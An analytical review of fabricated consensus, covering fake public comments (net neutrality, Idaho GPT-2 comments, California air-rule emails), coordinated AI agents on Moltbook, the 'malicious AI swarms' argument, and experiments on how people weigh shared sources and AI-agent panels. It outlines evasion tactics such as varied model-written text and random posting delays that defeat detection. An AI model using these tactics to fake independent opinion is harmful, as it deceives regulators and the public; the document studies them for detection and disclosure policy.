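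An AI notice also doesn't change the buyer's suspicion of common control, because independent advisers show the same notice. A duty to disclose common control would help her more, even when no adviser discloses anything, because the lack of disclosure would make common control less likely. Her earlier 10% suspicion that one operator dictates all five answers left her at 0.711 after five yeses. If half of such operators obeyed the duty, her suspicion of a panel that disclosed nothing would start at about 5%, and five yeses would give 0.794. If nine in ten obeyed, it would start at about 1%, and five yeses would give 0.930.

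Operators who dictate answers would lose the most by obeying the rules, so these gains depend on a real risk of getting caught. Technical certificates might make checking easier. Without them, an investigator has to trace each identity to its owner, and in the GovAssist case the FTC went to court without saying who had made the fake reviews.

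## Mass public comments and networks of AI accounts

The FTC's rule on fake independent opinions doesn't cover false comments to regulators, but the officials who read them face much the same problem as the heat-pump buyer. US agencies generally must publish a proposed regulation and let anyone comment on it. The comments can bring an agency facts and arguments it has missed, and they give it a rough idea of how many people care and which side they are on.

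A thousand copies of one letter provide no more facts than a single copy, but they are evidence of a thousand people's opinions if a thousand people decided to send them. Identical wording therefore doesn't prove fraud. A comment is fake if the person named on it doesn't exist or never agreed to it.

### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing the US "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York Attorney General Letitia James later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

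The broadband industry paid for the largest batch. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of major providers and trade groups called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. It hired six lead generators, firms that normally collect the details of possible customers. The firms were supposed to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the comments and attached real people's names without asking.

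James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the forgery, and her report, as quoted by Law&Crime, did not find that they had broken New York law. But the campaign would have misled the FCC even if the lead generators had done their job. Her office said the campaign disguised industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support", according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

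A single college student in California, on the other side of the argument, apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments. He used automated software to file them under made-up names. When a forger uses real people's names, those people may find out and complain. Made-up names avoid that risk, but anyone who tries to contact the supposed commenters will find nobody.

The wording of many of the comments showed that a program had generated them. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) describes the technique as "search and replace", in which a program reuses one base comment with small changes. A template with ten gaps and five interchangeable phrases for each gap yields more than nine million different comments. They all share the same structure, which a program can find by grouping the interchangeable phrases.

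This test finds templates, which are not always fakes. More than 21 million of the comments were recognisable as search-and-replace text, according to an abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. That is about three million more than James counted as fake, and the difference presumably includes form letters that real people chose to send. The same problem affects an earlier estimate in Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). Researchers who removed the likely fakes had only 800,000 comments left, whereas James's figures leave about four million. The vast majority of the 800,000 (as many as 99% in some cases) supported net neutrality. If the researchers' filter discarded form letters, the 99% describes people who wrote their own comments, who may not be typical of everyone who commented.

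The comments' wording also could not show who had paid for them. According to *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, BuzzFeed News reporters had investigated the fake comments in 2019, two years before James published her findings. Her office also had internal documents, which revealed the campaign's aims.

The FCC repealed the rules, but it is hard to say whether the fake comments influenced the decision. The two largest batches took opposing sides and were nearly equal in size, and an agency making a rule must consider comments but need not follow the majority. It is more certain that the fake comments made it impossible to gauge public opinion by counting the comments in the docket.

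### Generated comments in Idaho

Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that the 2017 attack was discovered because it was relatively crude. By 2021, a Harvard student named Weiss had already tried a better method, described in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. The experiment used a 2019 consultation about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho needed federal approval to change its programme, and the public could comment on a government website.

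Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, according to Input. His program wrote comments of 75 to 100 words, each different and relevant to the proposal, and sent them through a proxy server, which hides where internet traffic comes from. He stopped at 1,001, when his comments made up more than half of all those submitted, and then formally withdrew them. When he asked people whether each comment in a sample came from a human or a bot, they did no better than chance. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so a forger today could probably do at least as well.

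The small number of fake comments matters as much as the quality of their text. If 1,001 fakes were a majority, there were fewer than 1,001 real comments. Outnumbering the roughly four million genuine comments on net neutrality would take millions of fakes, which would give an investigator millions of examples to compare. Most consultations are much closer in size to Idaho's.

Weiss's readers judged comments one at a time, while an official has all of them and might notice, for instance, how many were 75 to 100 words long. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) similarly argues that coordinated influence on social networks shows only in the overall distribution of opinions. Each message looks normal, since people who try to spot AI text are right only 50% to 52% of the time.

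### Southern California's air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have set sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and put fees on new gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. It usually receives no more than a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected them by seven votes to five.

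The emails came from CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times established this from public records, and its article also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who has industry ties according to Canary Media, has taken credit for the campaign but did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for it.

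The evidence does not fully support the headline. CiviClick offers an AI tool that helps write custom letters in place of form letters, but it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and the company did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had earlier told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region to obtain the 20,000 messages, which would be a response rate of about 4%. Klink says the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. If so, the emails expressed residents' genuine opinions, even if AI wrote the text.

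To check whether the emails were genuine, the agency's cybersecurity staff contacted roughly 175 of the senders, and only five replied, according to Planning Magazine. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The five chose to reply, so they are hardly a random sample, but even if they were, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency drew no firm conclusion. Still, three denials in five replies would be surprising if nearly all the emails were genuine, unless people had forgotten clicking a button.

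Twenty-two state and local officials later asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a second one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, describes the comments as AI-generated, a stronger claim than the agency has made.

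People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had warned it to expect a legal challenge, and Klink lists almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that after the vote, members agreed 7–4 to consider less strict options because of the cost to owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electric grid.

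Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a press release on behalf of members of the air board, credits more than 250 people who spoke against the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 250 people took part in the meeting, but some of them supported the rules. The two sources therefore disagree about how many people opposed the rules, even though the meeting was public. The vote was 7–5, so the emails would have decided the outcome if they had changed only two votes.

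### Moltbook

The air agency had to guess who was behind its emails, but researchers could look up who owned the agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, because the site had left its database open. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how the company found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what it can open, but Moltbook had not set those restrictions, so Wiz could read the table of owners. The figure of about 17,000 people for 1.5 million agents comes from that table. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one owner could register, so a short program could have added millions.

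A few people with such programs may have registered most of the agents while thousands of others had one each, so the average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how control was distributed. The average also includes many inactive agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 185,000 agents, or some 12% of those registered, posted or commented in the first eight months. In the busiest week, soon after launch, about 124,000 were active, or roughly seven for each owner that Wiz found. Activity has since fallen by more than 90%.

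The table of owners also does not prove who wrote each post. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, anyone who found the key could post as any agent. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and people could post directly while posing as one.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on Moltbook run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person who tells an agent to post right away disrupts this schedule. Li measured how irregular each agent's posts were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the average gap. Li classed agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1.0 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15% as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced.

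Li's main check on this method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li expected if attentive humans were operating them. But Li attributes a rise in autonomous posting over the next few days to scheduled agents that needed no manual reconnection and came back before the humans. The two explanations can't both be right, which weakens the check.

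Even if the method works, agents that Li classes as autonomous may still be controlled by the same operator. If an operator told a hundred agents in advance to praise the same heat pump every four hours, their timing would be perfectly regular.

Timing gives better evidence about four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February 2026. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four.

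One script working through a list of accounts is a simpler explanation for the similar arrival times than unrelated programs watching for new posts. These accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a post, so separate programs would have had to wait for nearly the same length of time repeatedly.

The wording of the comments, however, seems to be evidence against a single operator. On a scale where higher values mean more similar text, Li found that each account's comments had an average similarity in meaning of 0.157 to one another, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li also allows that a single operator may have varied the text deliberately.

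Another of Li's figures is better explained by a common source. The average similarity between comments from different accounts in the group was 0.160, about the same as within each account. If four operators had each used their own instructions, comments from the same account would probably have been more alike than comments from different accounts. The comments look more like varied output from one source, posted under four names, although Li's data cannot rule out several operators using similar tools.

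### The argument about AI swarms

The four accounts did not try to hide their timing. In the *Science* paper *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of operations that would try to hide theirs. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. By their definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

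Their argument starts from the fact that people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. A swarm could run apparently unrelated accounts in many communities and have them "like" one another's posts, so that a view seems to have support from people who usually disagree. Readers would mistake these accounts for independent people, give their agreement too much weight and perhaps repeat the view themselves. Removing the fake accounts would then not undo the agreement, because some of it would come from real people.

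Some of what Schroeder and colleagues describe has already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. None of these meets Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. They call the harms of swarms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", and say these harms depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

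In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, one of the authors, sees signs that an industry is forming. He cites a cache of documents that describe GoLaxy as an influence system built on data harvesting and AI personas, and a start-up called Doublespeed that advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". These are evidence of intent and investment, but an advertisement doesn't show that the product changes anyone's mind.

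*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports that adding 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated network increased the share of members against abortion by 12.5% and the share against capitalism by 33.2%. The members were language models playing people, so the result may reflect how models respond to disagreement more than how voters do. Simulations like this are weaker evidence about voters than experiments that vary the number of AI advisers and measure real people's judgements.

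Earlier influence campaigns give reason to doubt how much networks of AI accounts can achieve. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large operation on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content. They reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, so it may not have failed entirely. They add that the accounts were run by people, who could only post so much and learn so quickly from the results, and that AI can help remove those limits.

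The second reply is plausible but untested. It also addresses the effort of writing better than the difficulty of reaching people. If most of the content went to 1% of users, producing a hundred times as much could have just sent more to those same users. AI would have to be better at entering communities that the Russian accounts never reached, which Schroeder and colleagues expect but do not demonstrate.

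The Russian result is less reassuring for a regulator or a buyer, because an operator who targets either one can easily reach them. Fake accounts on Twitter competed with everything else that millions of users read, but the California agency received all 20,000 emails, and the heat-pump buyer reads all five recommendations.

### Which traces survive varied text

Methods for detecting coordinated accounts usually assume that independent people rarely behave in very similar ways. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that most methods look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or closely matched timing. It also cites a study where bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated network of AI accounts. A language model can easily avoid repeating itself, so some of the evidence in these cases would be less reliable than the rest.

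| Operation | Evidence | Would it survive varied AI text? |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality comments | One template with small changes | No |
| Net neutrality comments | Real names used without consent | Yes, if someone asks the people named |
| Net neutrality comments | Payments and internal documents | Yes |
| California emails | Unusually high volume | Yes, unless the operator sends fewer |
| California emails | Denials from supposed senders | Yes, but only five people replied |
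| Moltbook agents | Table of owners | Yes |
| Four Moltbook accounts | Comments seconds apart | Yes, unless the operator adds random delays |

Weiss is not in the table because he disclosed his own role. He had varied the text of the comments and hidden his connection to them, and there was no real person who could deny having written them.

Volume and timing are also weak evidence because innocent people produce the same patterns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes also draw many people's attention to the same thing at once. The paper also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. A detector strict enough to catch a careful operator would probably also flag a neighbourhood group whose members all write to the council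 on the same evening. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate such groups, so they want detection to make attacks harder rather than to stop them all.

Contacting the supposed senders is harder to defeat when a forger has used real names, but it is slow and may produce few replies. The California agency received five from about 175 queries. It is now considering requiring a human to verify every submission. That would stop a program from filing comments on its own, but it would not stop a forger who pays people to click unless the check also confirmed each person's identity.

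The heat-pump buyer has less evidence to work with than any of these investigators. Five answers is not an unusual number, she sets the timing herself by asking, and a brand name doesn't give her a supposed sender to question. If the five brands vary their wording, she would need the operator's records of ownership, payments and instructions to tell whether they share a source. Such records came out through an attorney general's investigation in the net neutrality case and through a security failure on Moltbook.

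## Experiments on how people count repeated and shared sources

If investigators obtained such records and the heat-pump buyer learned that her five advisers share a source, she would have to give their agreement less weight. Experiments going back to the 1980s suggest that people often fail to do this, even when they know where the reports come from. The sources in these experiments are people, news articles and simple computer programs, because experiments with AI advisers are more recent.

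### One speaker or several

In the early 1980s the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that several speakers who each give a different argument are more persuasive than one speaker who gives all of the same arguments. They proposed that listeners think less about what a speaker says once they know his view, and that a new speaker makes them pay attention again. If so, extra speakers should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less persuasive, because attentive listeners also notice flaws. An operator with five decent arguments for the heat pump might therefore gain just by giving one to each brand, even if the buyer never counts how many advisers agree.

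*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which students saw a fellow student give either one argument or three for comprehensive exams at their university. Three arguments from the same speaker persuaded them no more than one did.

Weaver and colleagues suspected that repetition has a different effect, making an opinion seem more popular. They told 177 students at the University of Michigan that five New Jersey homeowners had discussed whether to preserve open space in the state. The students read either one statement in favour from a homeowner called Jim, three from Jim, or one each from Jim, Mark and John. They then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners agreed. The average estimate was 57% after one statement, 66% after three statements from Jim, and 72% after statements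 from three people.

Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues found that one person's three statements had 90% of the influence of three people. This figure apparently compares the estimates themselves, which makes the effect of repetition look larger than it was. On that measure, even Jim's single statement had 79% of the influence of three people. Compared with that single statement, Jim's repetition raised the estimate by 9 points and three people raised it by 15, so repetition had about 60% of the effect of three people.

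In a second study, 60 students imagined advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 3.45 after one supportive statement and 4.55 after three, whether the three came from one employee or from three different employees. With only about 20 students in each group, the last two averages may have matched exactly by chance.

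People might reasonably think that Jim repeats himself because he knows the group agrees with him. To rule out that explanation, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an email from one member of an invented Belgian party, who wanted a more moderate position on reproductive rights. Some students saw the same email three times, which appeared to come from a quirk in the email software. They estimated that 44% of the party agreed with him, while those who saw it once estimated 38%. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly reported how many people had written and whether the statements were identical. The effect is small, but it could influence an official who reads hundreds of form letters, even if she knows that they all come from one template.

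Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. People recall an opinion more easily when they have met it several times, and they take that ease as a sign that many others hold it. In a study of 196 students, those who had read three statements about open space from one person recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", faster than those who had read only one statement. But when the researchers allowed for this difference in speed, the effect of repetition fell only from 0.17 to 0.14 on a standardised scale, so familiarity, as measured here, explains a small part of the effect.

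Knowing a group's position gives some protection against being misled by one member's repetition. Among 110 Harvard students, repeated statements by one member of an invented Belgian party raised the estimated support for a more moderate position from 43% to 63%. Repeated statements by one member of the Republican Party, whose position on abortion the students already knew, had no such effect.

The protection may be short-lived, though. At Princeton, where students generally opposed setting up professional schools, one student's repeated statements in favour had no significant effect on immediate estimates of student support. Among participants who first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article, those who had seen three statements rated support at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 3.55 for those who had seen one.

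### Several articles, one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested something closer to the position of the buyer, who hears from five advisers rather than from one that repeats itself. Participants read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For one of these groups, each optimistic article cited a different expert, and for the other, all four cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their confidence that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

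Yousif and colleagues ran five such experiments with 240 people each. The table shows how much more confident people were than the comparison group.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| 3. Japan's economy, with readers asked to identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
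| 4. Japan's economy, counting only readers who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a high school | +23 | +4 |

In the first experiment, readers who identified every source correctly showed the same pattern, so the effect did not arise simply because readers missed the repeated name. The student essays were meant to rule out another explanation, that readers trust journalists to check an expert before quoting him. Students writing about tax policy could hardly have checked anything, and all the favourable essays gave the same six facts. Even so, four essays that shared one source counted for nearly as much with readers as four with different sources.

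In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which they would find more believable, articles that each cite their own source or articles that all cite the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the shared source and a third saw no difference. Those who chose separate sources then gained 20 points from articles with separate sources and 14 from articles with a shared one, a gap that was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 40 people, and a test of that size would usually miss a gap like this one. The phrase "a failure to distinguish" in the paper's subtitle is therefore too strong for these readers. Separate sources did slightly better in every experiment, so people may discount a shared source a little, but they don't discount it nearly enough to treat four articles as one.

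The bear story was the exception, because three more articles quoting the one student who claimed to have seen the bear added almost nothing. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when people cannot easily check the truth. Anyone at the school could have seen a bear, while a forecast about an economy requires expertise. An estimate of a heat pump's running costs over fifteen years is more like the economic forecast, since it is also hard to check.

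### Correlation neglect

A reader of the articles about Japan could defend her answer by saying that four journalists would not all have picked a bad expert. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) ruled out this defence because its sources were computers, which made no such choice. Correlation neglect is the habit of treating reports with a common source as if they were independent.

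The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer in that round was their average, 7.75.

The other group saw A's estimate of 12 and then three averages: A with B (10.5), A with C (11) and A with D (6). Doubling each average and subtracting 12 gives B, C and D's original estimates of 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer is still 7.75. Someone who averages the four messages gets 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of all of them.

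Enke and Zimmermann measure the error with a number χ, which is 0 for a person who corrects fully and 1 for a person who takes the messages as independent:

belief = m + (3/8) × χ × (a − r)

Here m is the average of the four original estimates, a is A's estimate and r is the average of the other three. The median answer in the example was 9.1, which gives a χ of about 0.64. The container held 10 items, so in this round the wrong method came closer to the truth. Such lucky results make it hard to learn the right method from experience.

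The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction expected from neglect. Participants had received a full explanation of the averages and had passed a quiz in which they worked some out. Neglect cost the people who saw the averages about €2.70 in earnings compared with the others. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the problem but did not reduce the error.

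The estimated share of people who neglected the correlation depends on the statistical model. Enke and Zimmermann fitted several models to the answers of the 94 people who saw averages in the main experiments. In the model with two types of people, 17% corrected almost fully and 83% mostly did not, with an average χ of 0.79 in the second group. In the model with three types, 14% corrected, 69% neglected the correlation strongly, and 17% gave answers too erratic to class easily as either. These estimates may not carry over even to a slightly different procedure. The median χ was 0.68 at normal stakes and 0.65 at triple stakes, but only 0.24 among 46 people who did the same task after reading the instructions at their own pace.

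When Enke and Zimmermann simplified the problem to two computers and one average, the error disappeared (median χ was zero), but in that version the average was already the right answer, so people had nothing to calculate. Some of the error came back when they kept the two computers but sent people more messages based on them. The buyer faces a similar difficulty if each extra adviser gives her another mixture of the same few documents.

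In the version of the experiment most useful for designing disclosures, 47 people learned about both arrangements, independent estimates and averages, and were told before each round which one applied. Their median χ was 0.02, although the arithmetic was as hard as before. A hint to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" had a very similar effect. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic once they saw that they needed to. Feedback helped much less. In an experimental market where 144 people traded on the same kind of averages and learned the true value after every round, the median χ was still 0.69.

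### When people do tell sources apart

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which people sometimes did give separate sources more weight. In a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, separate sources persuaded people more than a shared one, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Alister and others used mock social media posts and found a small average preference for separate experts, but only 23% of participants showed it consistently.

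Connor Desai and colleagues also note that people in earlier studies, when explaining their ratings, often said that an expert cited by many outlets must be especially credible. This reasoning is sound if each outlet chose the expert independently, like the follower who compares several gurus before picking one. In that case people should discount a shared source only partly, and part of what Yousif and colleagues call an illusion may be a fair inference. The buyer could not fairly make that inference if a single operator had told all five brands what to cite.

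Connor Desai and colleagues thought that earlier experiments might have used too few repetitions for people to notice that the sources were not independent. They showed participants mock X posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops. Everyone first read one post for and one against, then three batches of three posts in favour, rating their confidence after each batch. One group read about a different expert in every supporting post, while the other read about the same expert each time, in different words and from a different outlet.

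After four supporting posts, confidence had risen by a similar amount in both groups. Over the next six posts, it kept rising among people who read about different experts but levelled off among those who read about one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. Connor Desai and colleagues analysed 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second. The evidence that the groups diverged was moderate in the first (a Bayes factor of 6.7, meaning the data were about 6.7 times as likely if the groups diverged as if they did not) and very strong in the second (a Bayes factor of 38).

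The two groups read the same number of posts, so tiredness with the claim does not explain the difference. Growing distrust of an expert who keeps appearing might explain it, but that would differ from judging how much evidence the posts contain. Readers' confidence also levelled off without falling, so they kept whatever they had gained from the first few repetitions. People made no distinction at four posts but did at seven and ten, and the buyer's five advisers are closer to four.

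Another reason for caution is that both experiments used a single topic on which few people have strong views. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded people in the one-expert group who later picked out more than two expert names or a name that had not appeared. This is a reasonable attention check, but it means the results describe people who had largely kept track of the sources, and readers who skim would probably do worse.

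Participants also explained in writing how the experts had affected them, and two language models sorted the answers. People who had read about different experts more often said the citations had raised their confidence. When asked to imagine the other arrangement, people strongly preferred separate experts. But the questions stated whether the experts had been the same, so the answers don't show that people had thought about this while reading. The answers fit the fourth experiment by Yousif and colleagues, in which people endorsed the principle more readily than they applied it.

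### What a disclosure would have to do

Under the FTC's rule on reviews, a required disclosure must be easy to see. These experiments suggest that it also has to state the connection between the sources explicitly. In the articles about Japan, the expert's name was in blue underlined text, and most readers could identify it afterwards, but readers still gave four articles much more weight than one. If each of the five brands' websites had a line naming the operator, a buyer would still have to notice that the names match and then work out what that implies. If the notice also listed the other four brands, she wouldn't have to match the names herself. The 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes offers some support for stating the connection explicitly, since people responded to independence only when the researchers stressed it.

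Timing probably matters too. The Bonn students who corrected almost perfectly learned which arrangement applied just before they saw the numbers, whereas a full explanation at the start of the session was not enough for most of the others. But the successful group had also seen the two arrangements side by side, so the difference may not be due to timing. The Princeton study suggests that a correction can fade within minutes, although those students were protected by their knowledge of campus opinion rather than by a notice about sources. Asking readers to recall the sources after reading, as Yousif and colleagues did in their third experiment, helped slightly at best. When they set aside the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, a shared source did score lower than separate ones, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

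The wording should also make clear how little the extra reports add. A sentence such as "All five recommendations rely on one test, which the manufacturer carried out" is closer than a list of references to the bear story, in which readers discounted the repetition. The evidence for this advice is weaker, because the bear and economy stories differed in subject as well as in how plain the dependence was. The results of the simplified task in Bonn also support it, though that task removed the calculation too.

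None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that one party controls what several advisers say. In all of them the shared source was honest, or readers had no particular reason to doubt its honesty, so the right response was to count it once. A buyer who learns that a seller dictates the answers of five advisers should give those answers no weight. People who struggle to count four reports as one may find it easier to dismiss five from a source they distrust, or they may continue to half-believe them.

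## Experiments with panels of AI advisers

A person may follow several AI advisers because she takes their agreement as evidence that they are right, which psychologists call informational influence, or because she dislikes disagreeing with a group, which they call normative influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of trials. Discomfort probably explains much of that, since they could see the right answer. If the heat-pump buyer learns that her five advisers share an operator, she could correct a mistake about the evidence but still feel as much pressure to agree.

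### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether a group of AI agents can influence a person the way a group of people does. They randomly assigned participants to an online discussion with one, three or five agents. Each participant discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other.

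The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. Either three or five agents took turns presenting them, or a single agent presented them all in the same order. The language model GPT-4 added only short replies to what participants typed. Agents in a group also expressed agreement with one another, which a single agent could not do. They praised one another's points ("I couldn't agree with Cody more"), and some participants recalled the host pointing out that the others all agreed.

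The paper lists groups of 31, 32 and 30 people, which add up to 93, but elsewhere it gives a total of 94. Its statistics fit a total of 94, with 33 people in the three-agent group.

Participants answered five questions on each topic, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved their opinions an average of 0.509 points towards the agents' side, while a single agent moved them 0.161 points the other way. No other difference between group sizes was significant, including the one between three agents and five.

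The effect also depended on the topic. On video games, opinions moved 0.327 points towards the view of three agents but 0.219 points away from the view of a single agent. On self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference (p = 0.916). The video-game result doesn't independently confirm the result for disagreeing agents, because both analyses draw on the same conversations.

Song and colleagues tested whether participants' opinions became more extreme, meaning further from the middle of the scale, when the agents agreed with them. The distance from the middle grew by 0.580 points with five agents, 0.132 with three and 0.252 with one, and only the difference between five and three was significant. This is puzzling because a more extreme opinion is normally also a move towards agents who already agree, and the groups didn't differ in how far they moved towards the agents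 (p = 0.54). The two measures differ only for people who cross the middle of the scale, so the claim that five agents polarise people needs to be tested again.

The evidence that groups of agents create pressure is more consistent. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale, including "I felt like I had to agree with the agent(s)' opinion". When the agents disagreed with them, the average rating was 2.935 with one agent, 3.848 with three and 3.750 with five. On each topic, participants also felt significantly more pressure from five agents than from one. In written answers, pressure was mentioned by one person in the single-agent group, four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group, one of whom compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

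Age may account for some of this. The five-agent group averaged 32 years old, while the other two averaged between 38 and 39. Within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure, and scores on self-driving cars fell by about 0.035 points with each year of age. If the same slope held between groups, the age gap would explain about a third of the 0.70-point difference between the five-agent and one-agent groups.

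Informational influence did not differ significantly between group sizes on either topic, whether the agents agreed or disagreed. Song and colleagues conclude that people didn't take agreement among AI agents as a sign of accuracy, perhaps because they think the agents draw on the same system or data. If people generally reacted this way, the buyer would already be giving less weight to her five yeses.

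The evidence for it is thin, though. Song and colleagues measured informational influence with two statements about whether the agents had influenced and persuaded the participant. Neither was about whether the agents' agreement had made their view more believable. With about 30 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. They also did not ask their participants whether they saw the agents as one system, but took that idea from earlier research.

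They suggest that five disagreeing agents persuaded people less than three did because the pressure became strong enough to provoke resistance. They didn't measure resistance directly, and the written answers don't clearly support this explanation. The share of people who said disagreeing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

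Everyone in the experiment knew that the agents were AI, but they still felt the pressure. A notice of the kind that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires would have given them no new information. Song and colleagues recommend that social media platforms limit how many bots each organisation can run.

### Advisers that really differed

*More Isn't Always Better*, by Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba, used questions with right and wrong answers. Its 348 participants, online workers who took part in Japanese, made one of three kinds of prediction about real people from short profiles:

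- **Income:** whether someone in 1990s US census data earned more than $50,000 a year.
- **Recidivism:** whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years.
- **Dating:** whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

Participants judged 50 profiles each. They made a prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final decision. Before seeing any advice they were right 64% of the time.

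Each adviser was a decision tree, a program that predicts by working through a series of simple questions about the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on random selections from 500 other profiles, then kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles right, or 70%. GPT-4o turned each tree's three most important reasons into a short explanation.

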